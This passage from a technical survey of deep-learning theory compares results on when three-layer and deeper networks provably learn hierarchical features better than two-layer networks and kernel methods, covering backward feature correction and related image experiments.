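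Each block on its own is a random-features method, since it fits a linear function over random nonlinear features. But from the second block onwards, those features are computed from what the earlier blocks have learned. The sequence therefore matches Bengio's description, even though no block trains the weights inside its own nonlinearity. A two-layer network can train all its hidden weights at every step and still have no second layer of features. Training the hidden weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hierarchical learning.

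Allen-Zhu and Li contrast hierarchical learning with layerwise training, which they describe as training the first hidden layer with the others set to zero, then fixing it and training the second, and so on. They call an earlier result for a three-layer residual network "a weaker version of hierarchical learning" because the network's higher layer uses the features from below but doesn't help to correct them.

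They do count training one layer at a time as hierarchical when a temporary deep network is attached above the layer being trained. Their own algorithm also begins training the layers in stages, but it keeps adjusting the earlier layers after the later ones have joined. They apparently care more about whether a layer can learn with the help of layers above it than about the exact schedule.

Ren and colleagues take the opposite view. They train each layer once, in turn, and call the result hierarchical learning. This fits Bengio's definition, which requires higher features to be compositions of lower ones but doesn't require the lower ones to keep changing. Allen-Zhu and Li's stricter usage adds the claim that, for deep networks to succeed, lower layers need correction from higher ones. Whether that is true depends on the target and the training method, so the claim needs its own evidence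 and shouldn't be part of the definition.

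## What does one more layer provably add?

Under Allen-Zhu and Li's definition, hierarchical learning must reduce the number of examples or the time needed to learn. A proof that depth helps therefore needs both a guarantee that the deeper network learns some target and a lower bound showing that shallower learners need more examples or time to learn it. The simplest comparison is between three layers and two. Several theorems now make this comparison, but their lower bounds differ greatly in strength. Some cover every two-layer network, one covers only standard gradient descent, and others cover only kernel methods.

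### A target that two layers can't approximate

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, constructed a target function of a $d$-dimensional input that depends almost entirely on the input's length $|x|$. A three-layer network with width of order $d^{19/4}$ can approximate this target. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and these squares add up to $|x|^2$. Its second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to the sum. They proved that a two-layer network has at least some constant squared error on the same target unless its width is exponential in $d$.

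Their proof uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a sum of waves. A hidden unit's output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to its weight vector, so all its waves point along one line. Weighting the output by the chosen input distribution thickens this line into a tube. A two-layer network with $k$ units therefore contains only waves from $k$ tubes. At high frequencies, each tube covers only about an $e^{-d}$ fraction of all directions, while the target's waves are spread evenly over all of them. Unless $k$ is exponential in $d$, the tubes miss most of the target's waves. The argument works for weights of any size and almost any activation.

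However, the theorem covers only approximation, not training. Sometimes the property that makes a function hard for shallow networks also makes it hard for deep ones to learn. For example, Matus Telgarsky showed in 2015 that a narrow network with $k$ layers can compute a sawtooth function with about $2^k$ teeth, which much shallower networks can't approximate efficiently. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (Safran and Lee, 2021) cites a later proof that gradient methods fail to learn this kind of function even with a deep network. To explain the success of deep learning, a separation therefore needs a target that is hard for the shallow network but easy for the deeper one to learn.

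### Separations that include training

Safran and Lee found such a target in the ball indicator, which is 1 if $|x|\le\lambda$ and 0 otherwise, for a radius $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. Their network is

$$f(x)=\min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\mathrm{erf}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big)\Big),$$

where erf is the error function. The hidden weights $w_j$ and $b_j$ stay at their random starting values, and gradient descent trains only the $a_j$. The outer clipping makes the task easier, because the sum only has to be at least 1 inside the ball and at most 0 outside it. For suitable input distributions that are the same in every direction, training reaches any desired error with polynomially many examples, hidden units and steps. The constants are enormous, though: the proof asks for at least $12{,}000^4$ hidden units, or about $2\times10^{16}$.

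Safran and Lee proved two lower bounds for networks without the clipping. The first uses a distribution that often produces very long inputs, for which every two-layer network of less than exponential width has a squared error of at least a constant times $1/d^4$. This holds for all training algorithms, but for $d=100$ it only excludes errors below about $10^{-8}$, ignoring the constant. The second bound uses bounded inputs and applies to larger errors, but it covers only gradient descent with standard step sizes and starting weights. That algorithm needs time roughly exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ to reach a squared error $\varepsilon$ below $1/400$.

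The extra layer in this result is a fixed clipping function with no weights, so the theorem shows the value of one more nonlinearity. The theorem doesn't show hierarchical learning, because no layer learns features for another to use.

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both hidden layers, for the target $\max(0,1-|x|)$. Their network first computes a single number $F(x)$ and then applies a layer of ReLUs to it:

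$$F(x)=\frac1{m_1}\sum_{i=1}^{m_1}|w_i|\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),\qquad f(x)=\frac1{m_2}\sum_{j=1}^{m_2}\sigma\big(v_jF(x)+c_j\big).$$

The vectors $w_i$ start in random directions. In a very wide network they cover all directions evenly, so $F(x)$ is a multiple of $|x|$ before training. For $d=100$ and $w_i$ of length 1, $F(x)$ is about $0.04\,|x|$. The second layer could then fit the target with $v_j=-25$ and $c_j=1$. In the infinite-width limit, the $w_i$ change length during training but not direction.

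Most of the proof deals with finite networks, where $F(x)$ is only approximately a multiple of $|x|$ and small deviations could grow. Ren, Zhou and Ge show that the loss is roughly the error that would remain if $F(x)$ were exactly a multiple of $|x|$, plus a term proportional to the squared deviation from such a multiple. Gradient descent on the second term keeps the deviation small. Polynomial width and training time are enough, but the proof uses exact averages over the inputs, so it gives no sample complexity.

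Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved the matching lower bound in a 2019 paper, for all two-layer networks of polynomial width. The bound applies only when the required error is of order $1/d^6$ or smaller, which for $d=100$ is around $10^{-12}$. A more serious limitation is that the useful feature $|x|$ comes from the symmetry of the random initialization, so the lower layer doesn't have to learn anything about the target. Ren and colleagues leave open what happens if the target depends on the length of the input's projection onto an unknown subspace, which the first layer would have to learn.

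### Forward feature learning

The lower layer does have to learn its feature from the labels in Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* Their targets have the form

$$y=F(x)+\alpha\,G(F(x)),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are two-layer networks with smooth activations, $\alpha$ is small, and the labels are vectors. The learner is a three-layer residual network:

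$$s(x)=A\,\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad f(x)=s(x)+A\,\sigma\big(V s(x)+c\big).$$

The matrix $A$ is random and fixed. SGD trains the weights and biases of both hidden layers at the same time. The theorem holds for any distribution over inputs of length 1.

The simple part $F$ makes up most of the label, so the first layer learns it to within an error of about $\alpha$. The second layer then learns $G$ from this approximation. If $G$ is smooth, an error of $\alpha$ in its input changes $\alpha G$ by only about $\alpha^2$, and the whole network reaches an error of about $\alpha^2$. For $\alpha=0.1$, ignoring constants, the network's error is about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for a learner that found only $F$. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process forward feature learning.

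The first layer's error of about $\alpha$ also enters the output directly, through the term $s(x)$. Joint training lets the second layer compensate for this error. If the first layer learns $F+\alpha R$ for some function $R$, the second can learn $\alpha(G(F)-R)$. Freezing the first layer before training the second might leave an error of $\alpha$ that the second layer can't remove.

To compare the network with kernels, Allen-Zhu and Li use a target with $k$ hidden bits $z_1,\dots,z_k$, each equal to $\pm1$, among the $d$ input coordinates. The $j$th label is

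$$y_j=z_j+\alpha\,z_1z_2\cdots z_k.$$

Up to constants, the network needs about $d/\alpha^8$ examples to bring the squared error close to $\alpha^4$, while a kernel method needs about $d^k$ to bring the error below $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=d^{-0.1}$, $d=1{,}000$ and $k=3$, the network needs about 250,000 examples and the kernel method about a billion. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a lower bound on the running time of linear regression over any fixed list of features.

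Neither bound covers two-layer networks that learn their features. For $k=2$ and a fixed $\alpha$, the first label is $z_1+\alpha z_1z_2$, a simple staircase. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn it from a number of examples proportional to $d$. The kernel comparison therefore doesn't show that the third layer is necessary.

In their 2020 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li point out that applying a kernel method twice gives the same error of $\alpha^2$. The first round learns an approximation $F'$ that is within $\alpha$ of $F$. The second round takes both $x$ and $F'(x)$ as inputs and learns $F(x)+\alpha G(F'(x))$. It can correct the first round's error in $F$ because it still has access to $x$. They call this method non-hierarchical, but that is debatable, since the second round builds on a feature that the first round learned from the labels.

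They also note that the labels reveal the intermediate features. In the example with hidden bits, the sign of $y_j$ is $z_j$ whenever $\alpha<1$. If the label is a single number, their 2019 theorem gives no advantage over kernels. The theorem also does not show that the first layer's error falls below $\alpha$, which would require backward feature correction.

### A polynomial of a hidden polynomial

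Wang, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks*, studied targets whose intermediate feature doesn't appear separately in the label. The inputs are Gaussian and the label is $y=g(p(x))$, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ and $g$ is a one-variable polynomial of degree $q$. A single-index target is the case $k=1$. Their network is

$$s(x)=\sum_j u_j\,\sigma_1(v_j\cdot x+t_j),\qquad f(x)=s(x)+\sum_i c_i\,\sigma(a_i\,s(x)+b_i),$$

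with a polynomial activation $\sigma_1$ of degree $k$ in the first hidden layer and ReLUs in the second. The weights $v_j$, $t_j$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are random and never change. Gradient descent first trains the $u_j$, then freezes them and trains the $c_i$ on a second set of examples.

All the $c_i$ start at zero, so in the first stage the network is just $s(x)$, and training fits the best degree-$k$ polynomial to the labels. For the targets in the theorem, this polynomial is close to a multiple of $p$. The second stage then has to learn a function of only one variable.

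For example, let $L=d/2$ and

$$p(x)=\frac{x_1x_2+x_3x_4+\cdots+x_{d-1}x_d}{\sqrt L},\qquad y=p(x)^3.$$

To find the best quadratic approximation to $y$, first calculate its correlation with $x_1x_2$. Write $q=x_1x_2$ and let $R$ be the sum of the other $L-1$ products, so that $p=(q+R)/\sqrt L$. Since $q$ and $R$ are independent and have mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,q]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^4]+3\,\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[R^2]}{L^{3/2}}=\frac{9+3(L-1)}{L^{3/2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\Big(3+\frac6L\Big).$$

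The other products in $p$ have the same correlation with $y$. Every quadratic term not in $p$ has zero correlation with $y$, because changing the signs of suitable coordinates reverses the sign of its product with $y$. The best quadratic approximation is therefore $(3+6/L)\,p$.

For $d=1{,}000$, this is $3.012\,p$, which accounts for about 60% of the average squared label. In the second stage, the ReLUs receive $s\approx3.012\,p$ and only have to fit $(s/3.012)^3-s$.

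For other targets the approximation isn't exact, but a similar argument works. Wang and colleagues require $p$ to be a sum of about $d$ independent parts of similar size, which makes its distribution nearly Gaussian. A polynomial of degree $k$ that is uncorrelated with $p$ is then usually almost independent of $p$, so it has little correlation with $g(p)$.

The link $g$ must also have information exponent 1. If $y=p^2-1$, the best quadratic approximation shrinks to zero as $d$ grows, so the first stage doesn't find $p$.

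The method needs slightly more than $d^k$ examples, while kernel methods need about $d^{kq}$. In the example, $d=1{,}000$, $k=2$ and $q=3$, so ignoring constants, the method needs a million examples and kernel methods need $10^{18}$. But the error guaranteed by the theorem falls slowly as examples are added. With $d^{k+3a}$ examples, for $a$ between 0 and 1, the squared error is about $d^{-a}$. In the example, guaranteeing a squared error of about 0.1 therefore takes about a billion examples.

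When $p$ is quadratic, no algorithm can in general learn it from far fewer than $d^2$ examples, since a quadratic has about $d^2/2$ coefficients. An earlier method, from *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023), needs about $d^4$. According to Wang and colleagues, it learns the feature with a single large gradient step, which makes the second layer's inputs about $d^{-2}p(x)$. Sampling noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so it falls to this level only when $n$ is about $d^4$. Taking many steps instead lets the network fit the whole quadratic.

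Wang and colleagues also trained all the weights together in simulations with a cubic $p$, the link $z^3$ and up to 40 input dimensions. The test error fell close to zero at roughly $d^3$ examples, or 64,000 for $d=40$, and $s(x)$ became almost perfectly correlated with $p$. This suggests the two-stage schedule isn't essential.

Each stage is a kernel method, but the second uses a feature that the first learned. This is another borderline case under Allen-Zhu and Li's definition. The weights inside the hidden units stay random, so the method meets the definition only if the weighted sum $s(x)$ counts as a learned layer.

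### From $d$ variables to a few

A learned layer can also reduce the number of variables the next layer has to handle. In the example, the first stage turned a problem in $d$ variables into a problem in one. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (Fu, Nichani and colleagues, 2024) extends this to $r$ quadratic features, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. The target is $g(p_1(x),\dots,p_r(x))$, where $g$ has degree $q$ and the inputs $x$ are uniform on a sphere.

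The first hidden layer stays random. The algorithm takes one large gradient step on the second hidden layer, redraws its biases, and trains the output weights on new examples. This is Damian and colleagues' one-step method with quadratic features in place of directions, and it needs similar conditions. The average Hessian of $g$ must have full rank, and the target must have almost no part that is linear in the features. The target $p_1^2+\dots+p_r^2$ meets these conditions once its mean is subtracted.

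The first stage searches a space of about $d^2/2$ quadratic functions for the few combinations, or features, that the target depends on. For a suitable target, this takes about $d^4$ examples. The second stage is a problem in only $r$ variables and takes about $r^q$ examples, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For $d=1{,}000$, $r=3$ and $q=4$, that is a trillion examples for the first stage and 81 for the second. A kernel method needs about $d^{2q}$ examples, or $10^{24}$ in this case. If a new target uses the same features with a different $g$, only the second stage has to be repeated. For $q=2$, however, both methods need about $d^4$ examples.

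The reduction to $r$ variables is approximate, and the theorem's guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Fu and colleagues' error bound includes the term $r^{q+2}/d^{1/6}$. With $r=3$ and $q=4$, this drops below 1 only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{17}$. Another term requires the random layer to have more than about $d^6$ units. The $d^4$ examples are close to the minimum for methods that learn their features in one gradient step, so learning from substantially fewer examples would require more steps.

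### Which shallow learners the bounds rule out

The table lists what each result trains and which shallower learners its lower bound covers.

| Result | Layers trained | Lower bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | None | All two-layer networks of less than exponential width, at constant error |
| Safran and Lee, long inputs | Output weights, below a fixed clipping function | All two-layer networks of less than exponential width, at squared error below order $1/d^4$ |
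| Safran and Lee, bounded inputs | Same | Standard gradient descent on two-layer networks, at squared error below $1/400$ |
| Ren, Zhou and Ge | Both hidden layers | All two-layer networks of polynomial width, at error of order $1/d^6$ or below |
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) | Both hidden layers | Kernel methods and linear regression on fixed features |
| Wang and colleagues | The sum $s(x)$, then the output weights | Kernel methods |
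| Fu and colleagues | Second hidden layer, then the output weights | Kernel methods |

Some of these theorems give bounds that cover all two-layer networks, but their targets depend on $|x|$, and the trained networks can handle those without learning a lower-level feature from the labels. In the others, the network does learn such a feature from the labels, but the bounds cover only kernels and other methods with fixed features. So none of them shows that a three-layer network beats every two-layer network by learning one feature and building on it.

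A two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate a hierarchical polynomial of constant total degree, as random features can. For these targets, any advantage of a third layer must therefore lie in how many examples or steps training takes, rather than in what the network can represent. Existing guarantees for two-layer networks are little help with a target like $p^3$, because they require the target to depend on only a few directions and $p$ depends on all $d$. But the lack of a guarantee isn't a lower bound, and a two-layer network might still learn such targets from far fewer examples than a kernel method needs.

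## How do lower layers improve when higher layers are trained with them?

In the 2019 result for three-layer networks, the lower layer learns its part of the target only to within an error of about $\alpha$, and nothing in the proof reduces that error later. Such errors could be serious in a network with many layers, because each layer builds on the errors of the layers below. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that joint training can remove these errors for one class of deep targets. A lower layer trained alone distorts its features to make up for parts of the target that it can't represent. Once higher layers learn those parts, the distortion no longer helps fit the target, and training improves the lower layer's features.

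### A target made of squares

The target is itself a deep network, with $z^2$ as its activation. Layer 0 is the input $x$, and layer 1 contains the squares of the inputs with their means subtracted. Every later layer squares weighted sums of earlier layers, and the label adds up all the units from layer 2 upwards:

$$G_\ell=\Big(\sum_j W_{\ell,j}\,G_j\Big)^2,\qquad y=\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\alpha_\ell\sum_i G_{\ell,i}(x).$$

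The square applies to each unit separately. Each layer doubles the degree, so the units in layer $\ell$ are polynomials of degree $2^\ell$. With $L=5$, the label is a polynomial of degree 32.

From layer 3 upwards, each layer takes input from the layer directly below and, through skip connections, from at least one layer three or more levels down. It takes no input from the layer two levels down. The learner network has the same connections and more units per layer.

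This structure makes the target much easier to learn in stages than all at once. Learning a quadratic function takes a number of examples polynomial in the number of its variables, whereas learning a general polynomial of degree 32 in $d$ variables directly takes about $d^{32}$ examples. A network that already has the features of layer $\ell-1$ only has to learn quadratic functions of them to get layer $\ell$.

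The weights $\alpha_\ell$ start at $\alpha_2=1$ and must decrease with depth, so each layer contributes less to the label than the layer below it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap.

### The correction cycle in a small example

They explain the process with a target that has only four inputs and two trainable layers:

$$x_1^4+x_2^4+\alpha\big((x_1^4+x_3)^2+(x_2^4+x_4)^2\big).$$

The lower layer can compute squares of weighted sums of the $x_i^2$, and the higher layer can do the same with the lower layer's outputs and the raw inputs. Ideally the lower layer learns $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$, and the higher layer uses them to build the rest.

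Fitting $x_1^4+x_2^4$ isn't enough for this, because the lower layer could fit it with the wrong features. For example,

$$x_1^4+x_2^4=\tfrac15(x_1^2+2x_2^2)^2+\tfrac15(2x_1^2-x_2^2)^2,$$

but the higher layer can't build $(x_1^4+x_3)^2+(x_2^4+x_4)^2$ from the two squares on the right. Extra units solve this problem. From a random start, the lower layer learns many features of the form $(r_ix_1^2+s_ix_2^2)^2$, with different coefficients $r_i$ and $s_i$. Three such features are generally enough to recover $x_1^4$, $x_1^2x_2^2$ and $x_2^4$ separately. The extra width therefore gives the next layer a richer set of features to work with, besides any help it gives to training the current layer.

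A second problem remains however wide the layer is. The lower layer can't represent the terms of degree 8, but it can approximate them slightly. For some input distributions, the lower layer trained alone fits the target best by learning $(x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2$ in place of $x_1^4$, and by distorting $x_2^4$ in the same way with a small multiple of $x_4^2$.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the unwanted terms $\alpha x_3^2$ and $\alpha x_4^2$ over-fitting, but more examples wouldn't remove them, because these terms don't come from noise or a shortage of data.

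When the higher layer trains on these features, it learns $\alpha\big((x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2+x_3\big)^2$ instead of $\alpha(x_1^4+x_3)^2$. Its input is wrong by about $\alpha$, and the factor $\alpha$ in front reduces the resulting error to about $\alpha^2$. The lower layer was previously fitting a missing term of size $\alpha$, but now only about $\alpha^2$ is missing, so further training can reduce its unwanted coefficient to about $\alpha^2$. That improves the higher layer's input, which reduces the missing part to about $\alpha^3$, and so on.

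The table covers the first half of the target at $x_1=x_3=1$ with $\alpha=0.1$, and $c$ is the unwanted coefficient of $x_3^2$. The correct values are 1 for the lower feature and 0.4 for the higher term.

| $c$ | Lower feature, $(1+c)^2$ | Higher term, $0.1\big((1+c)^2+1\big)^2$ | Error in the higher term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.488 | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 1.020 | 0.4081 | 0.0081 |
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.4008 | 0.0008 |

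Before the higher layer trains, the whole 0.4 is missing. If the lower layer is then frozen, as in layerwise training, its features stay at $c=0.1$. In joint training, both kinds of improvement happen at once.

The cycle needs a small $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.3$ and $c=0.3$, the error at the same point is 0.69 in the lower feature and 0.97 in the higher term. The higher layer's error is then larger than the error it started from, so we have no reason to expect the cycle to converge.

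### How realistic is the information gap?

For classification, the gap means that higher layers are needed for fewer inputs. Suppose the label is the sign of $x_0+G(x)$, where $G$ is the deep target, scaled to have variance 1, and $x_0$ is an extra Gaussian input. Then the layers below $\ell$ determine the label for all but about a fraction $\alpha_\ell$ of inputs. If $\alpha_5=0.01$, layers 5 and above are needed to classify only about 1% of inputs.

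To show that real data behave similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 16 different depths. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with two hidden layers already classified more than 75% of images correctly, and increasing the depth from 7 to 8 raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a network with three hidden layers put the right class among its top ten guesses for 86.64% of images.

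The gap predicts these diminishing returns, but they measure only how well trained networks of each depth perform, so they don't show that the labels of photographs are a sum of terms that shrink as their degree rises. Still, the gap seems to matter for training. In the 2019 paper's experiments, deep networks failed to learn hierarchically without it, even when a hierarchical network generated the labels.

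### What the theorems prove

The main theorem covers Gaussian inputs and some mixtures of Gaussians. The target's weight matrices must be well-conditioned, meaning they don't stretch or shrink any direction too much, and its layers must be narrow. A variant of SGD reaches a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ in polynomial time, with probability at least 0.99, given a number of examples polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. The exponent in the polynomial doesn't depend on $L$. The network has to learn every layer of the target to reach an error below $\alpha_L$, because ignoring the last layer would leave an error of about $\alpha_L$.

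The result extends to labels that don't come exactly from such a network. The learner's squared error is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ plus slightly more than the squared error of the best network in the class. The result also extends to the classification problem with the extra input $x_0$, where the learner misclassifies at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

The number of layers may grow with $d$, but only more slowly than $\log\log d$, which is about 5.4 for $d=10^{100}$. So the theorem covers "very deep" networks only in the sense that it sets no fixed limit on depth. It also restricts width severely. In its simplest version, layer 2 can have at most $d^{1/81}$ units, even with the most favourable constants. For just two units, $d$ must be at least $2^{81}$, or about $2\times10^{24}$, and $\alpha_3$ can then be at most $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002. The theorem therefore shows that polynomial-time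 learning of this kind is possible in principle, but gives no estimate for networks of realistic size.

A second theorem describes the correction itself. Let $S^*_j$ be the weighted sums that the target squares in layer $j$, and $S_j$ the learner's version of them. If the learner's layers up to $\ell$ predict the label with squared error $\varepsilon^2$, then for every layer $j\le\ell$ there is a rotation $U_j$ such that, up to constants,

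$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|S^*_j(x)-U_jS_j(x)\big|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_j^2}.$$

The term $\alpha_{\ell+1}$ measures what the higher layers have yet to learn. If $\alpha_2=1$, $\alpha_3=0.1$ and $\alpha_4=0.01$, the bound on the error in layer 2's features is about 0.1 when only layer 2 has trained, and falls to about 0.01 after layer 3 has learned its part. Once all the layers are training, $\alpha_{L+1}=0$ and only $\varepsilon$ remains in the bound.

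The theorem also implies that the corrections are small, because the lower features are already nearly right when the higher layers start to learn.

### Why a low loss isn't enough

The second theorem holds only along the path that training takes. Other networks could have the same low loss but the wrong features. For instance, with $\alpha_2=1$ and $\alpha_3=0.1$, layer 2 could add $0.1F'$ to its output for some low-degree function $F'$, and layer 3 could subtract the same amount. The prediction wouldn't change, but layer 2's features would be wrong.

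Allen-Zhu and Li rule this out by looking at the highest-degree terms. Only layer $\ell+1$ can produce terms of degree $2^{\ell+1}$, so if the prediction is accurate, their coefficients must nearly match the target's. The proof compares coefficients because comparing function values would weaken the bound by a factor that grows with $d$. For example, the polynomial $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i(x_i^2-1)$ typically has size about 1, but its degree-2 part has size about $\sqrt d$.

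Different weights can match the same highest-degree coefficients, because products such as $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$ are the same polynomial. The skip connections remove this ambiguity by adding terms of slightly lower degree. In these terms, each product combines a feature from the layer below with one from much further down, so the two features can't change places. The proof works down through the degrees in this way until it has determined the layer's weights up to a rotation.

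The remaining step shows that training doesn't get stuck. As long as the loss is well above the error that the untrained layers make unavoidable, either the gradient isn't close to zero or the loss curves downwards in some direction. SGD with a little added noise can then keep reducing the loss.

### Changes to ordinary SGD

Allen-Zhu and Li describe their algorithm as almost plain SGD, but it has several additions.

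| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A layer starts training only when the loss falls below a threshold; the layers below it keep training | Each new layer starts with lower features that are already nearly right |
| Each layer has a wide set of weights and a narrow copy, and penalties keep the two consistent (a form of distillation) | The wide set avoids bad stationary points; the narrow copy removes errors in the surplus dimensions |
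| A singular value decomposition (SVD) sets the narrow copy once, when it first joins training | Finds how many units the target has in that layer and gives the copy a good start |
| During training, the squared activation levels off for large inputs | Keeps rare, huge values from dominating; without this, the proof would need about $d^{2^L}$ examples |
| The updates include small random noise, and the penalty on large weights shrinks as the loss falls | Helps training to leave saddle points |
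| The learner tries different connection patterns and values of $\alpha_\ell$ | The network has to match the target's structure |

The added distillation penalties and SVD are mostly not responsible for what the theorem attributes to SGD. The penalties act on each layer separately, so they can't carry information from a higher layer to a lower one. The SVD runs only once per layer, and the loss is still about $\alpha_\ell^2$ afterwards. Therefore, the gradient of the prediction error corrects the lower features.

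The staged schedule is also less artificial than it looks. In experiments on images, adding layers in stages while still training the earlier ones gave nearly the same accuracy as training all the layers from the start. But the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm people normally use. In particular, ordinary training has no counterpart to the narrow copies.

### Lower bounds for other learners

The comparison with kernel methods uses targets with one unit per layer on Gaussian inputs. For at least 99% of these targets, any kernel method with at most

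$$\frac{1}{1000}\binom{d}{2^{L-1}}$$

examples has a squared error of at least about $\alpha_L^2$, up to a factor smaller than any power of $d$. For $L=3$, the number of examples is about $d^4/24{,}000$. The same bound applies to the number of features in a linear regression on fixed features.

The proof resembles the argument about parities. Once the sizes of the inputs are fixed and only their signs vary, the highest-degree part of the target is the parity of a hidden set of $2^{L-1}$ signs. There are $\binom{d}{2^{L-1}}$ such sets, and their parities are orthogonal. A kernel method with $n$ examples can only output combinations of $n$ functions, so it can't approximate most of these parities. As stated, the bound requires $L$ to be at most $(\log\log d)/100$, so it too applies only when $d$ is enormous.

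Another bound applies to two-layer networks whose activation is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$. If the width of such a network is below $d^{2^{o(L)}}$, its squared error is at least $\alpha_L^2$ divided by a factor that depends only on $L$. This bound limits what the network can approximate, so it holds for any training method.

A variant of this bound, for units that receive both the inputs and their squares, shows how the proof works. The hard target contains the term

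$$\Big(\frac{x_1^4+\dots+x_d^4}{d}\Big)^p,\qquad p=2^{L-2}.$$

One can arrange some of a function's highest-degree coefficients in a square matrix with $(d/p)^p$ rows. The target's matrix is the identity, which has full rank. Each hidden unit contributes a matrix of rank one, so the network needs a number of units proportional to $(d/p)^p$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $L=4$, this is about four billion, ignoring the constant factor.

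This argument works only because the activation's degree is limited. A ReLU isn't a polynomial, so it has no highest-degree term to compare with the target's. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network must fail. In the 2023 conference abstract, Allen-Zhu and Li list two-layer networks, layerwise training and repeated kernel methods among the simpler algorithms that they don't know to be efficient.

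They give reasons to doubt that repeated kernel methods would work. After a fixed number of rounds, the remaining problem would still be to learn a polynomial whose degree grows and whose number of variables is a power of $d$, which is too much for a kernel method. With a growing number of rounds, the method would resemble layerwise training, and errors in the early features would remain. This second reason is plausible but unproven, because nobody has shown that every layerwise method fails on these targets. The theorems therefore show that backward correction happens and is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

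### Experiments on images

The image experiments date from 2020 and 2021 and use convolutional networks of that period. In the simplest one, Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, for 80 epochs (passes through the data). By then, that layer's features had stopped changing. When they trained all five layers for another 120 epochs, the first layer's features became visibly cleaner.

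In a more informative experiment on CIFAR-100, the first $\ell$ convolutional layers of a 34-layer residual network were trained as a short network of their own. Some or all of these layers were then frozen, and the rest of the full network was trained. The table gives the accuracy of ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks.

| Training | $\ell=7$ | $\ell=11$ | $\ell=21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
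| First $\ell$ layers only | 67.9% | 71.5% | 80.9% |
| Freeze all $\ell$, train the rest | 76.9% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Unfreeze the last 2 of them | 79.8% | 77.4% | 81.3% |
| Unfreeze the last 4 | 81.9% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Unfreeze the last 6 | 83.2% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Unfreeze the last 8 | | 82.2% | 81.9% |
| Train all layers | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

For $\ell=7$, freezing lowers accuracy by six percentage points, and unfreezing six of the seven layers restores all of it. For $\ell=21$, accuracy stays more than a point below that of full training even with eight layers unfrozen. Freezing only the first layer makes almost no difference, giving 83.1% against 83.2% for full training. For single networks with $\ell=7$, the gap is larger, with 70.6% for freezing and 79.4% for full training.

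These results are good evidence that layers trained as a short network aren't the best ones for a deep network to build on. They are weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. A short network passes its features straight to a classifier, so it may discard information that deeper layers could have used. That would also lower the accuracy after freezing, even if the short network did not imitate higher-degree terms.

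The experiment also shows that small corrections to the lower weights are enough for full accuracy. For $\ell=7$, the weight vectors after short training and after full training have an average correlation of 0.958, whereas the short-trained weights have a correlation of only 0.054 with their random starting values. The "train all" runs included a penalty that kept the lower weights close to those of the short network, so the high correlation doesn't show how far the weights would move in ordinary training.

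In a separate comparison, they trained networks strictly one layer at a time, with a classifier on top that they discarded after each stage. Joint training already performed better at the second hidden layer. For networks of moderate width, layerwise training stopped improving after about three layers, while joint training kept improving with more layers.

The comparison of deep networks with kernels depends somewhat on how the images are prepared. With random preprocessing, the tangent kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 81.40% to 88.36%, which closes almost half of its gap to the deep ReLU network. The quadratic network in that comparison used $z+0.1z^2$ instead of the theorem's $z^2$ because it trained more stably. So the experiment only loosely supports using quadratic activations as a model of ReLUs.

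### Lower features that only higher layers reveal

In the theorem, a lower layer finds roughly the right features by itself, and higher layers refine them. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger effect, in which a lower layer can't find some features at all until a higher layer has learned something.

The effect comes from the form of the gradient. For a unit in a lower layer of a deep network, a gradient step on half the squared error changes the weights by

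$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,g(x)\,z(x)\big],$$

where $z$ is the unit's input and $g$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the unit's weighted sum. While the layers above are untrained, their contribution to $g$ is close to a random constant. After they have learned, it varies with the features they compute, so it can bring out a signal that the label alone doesn't show.

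A simplified version of their target is $y=Q+ZS$. Here $S$ depends on lower features that the network hasn't found yet, and $Q$ and $Z$ depend on features that it can find. Suppose that $S$ is independent of $Q$ and $Z$, that all three average to zero, and that $Z^2$ and $S^2$ average to 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,S]=\mathbb{E}[Q]\,\mathbb{E}[S]+\mathbb{E}[Z]\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]=0,$$

so the label has no correlation with $S$. But if a higher layer has learned $Z$, the gradient below can contain the factor $Z$, and

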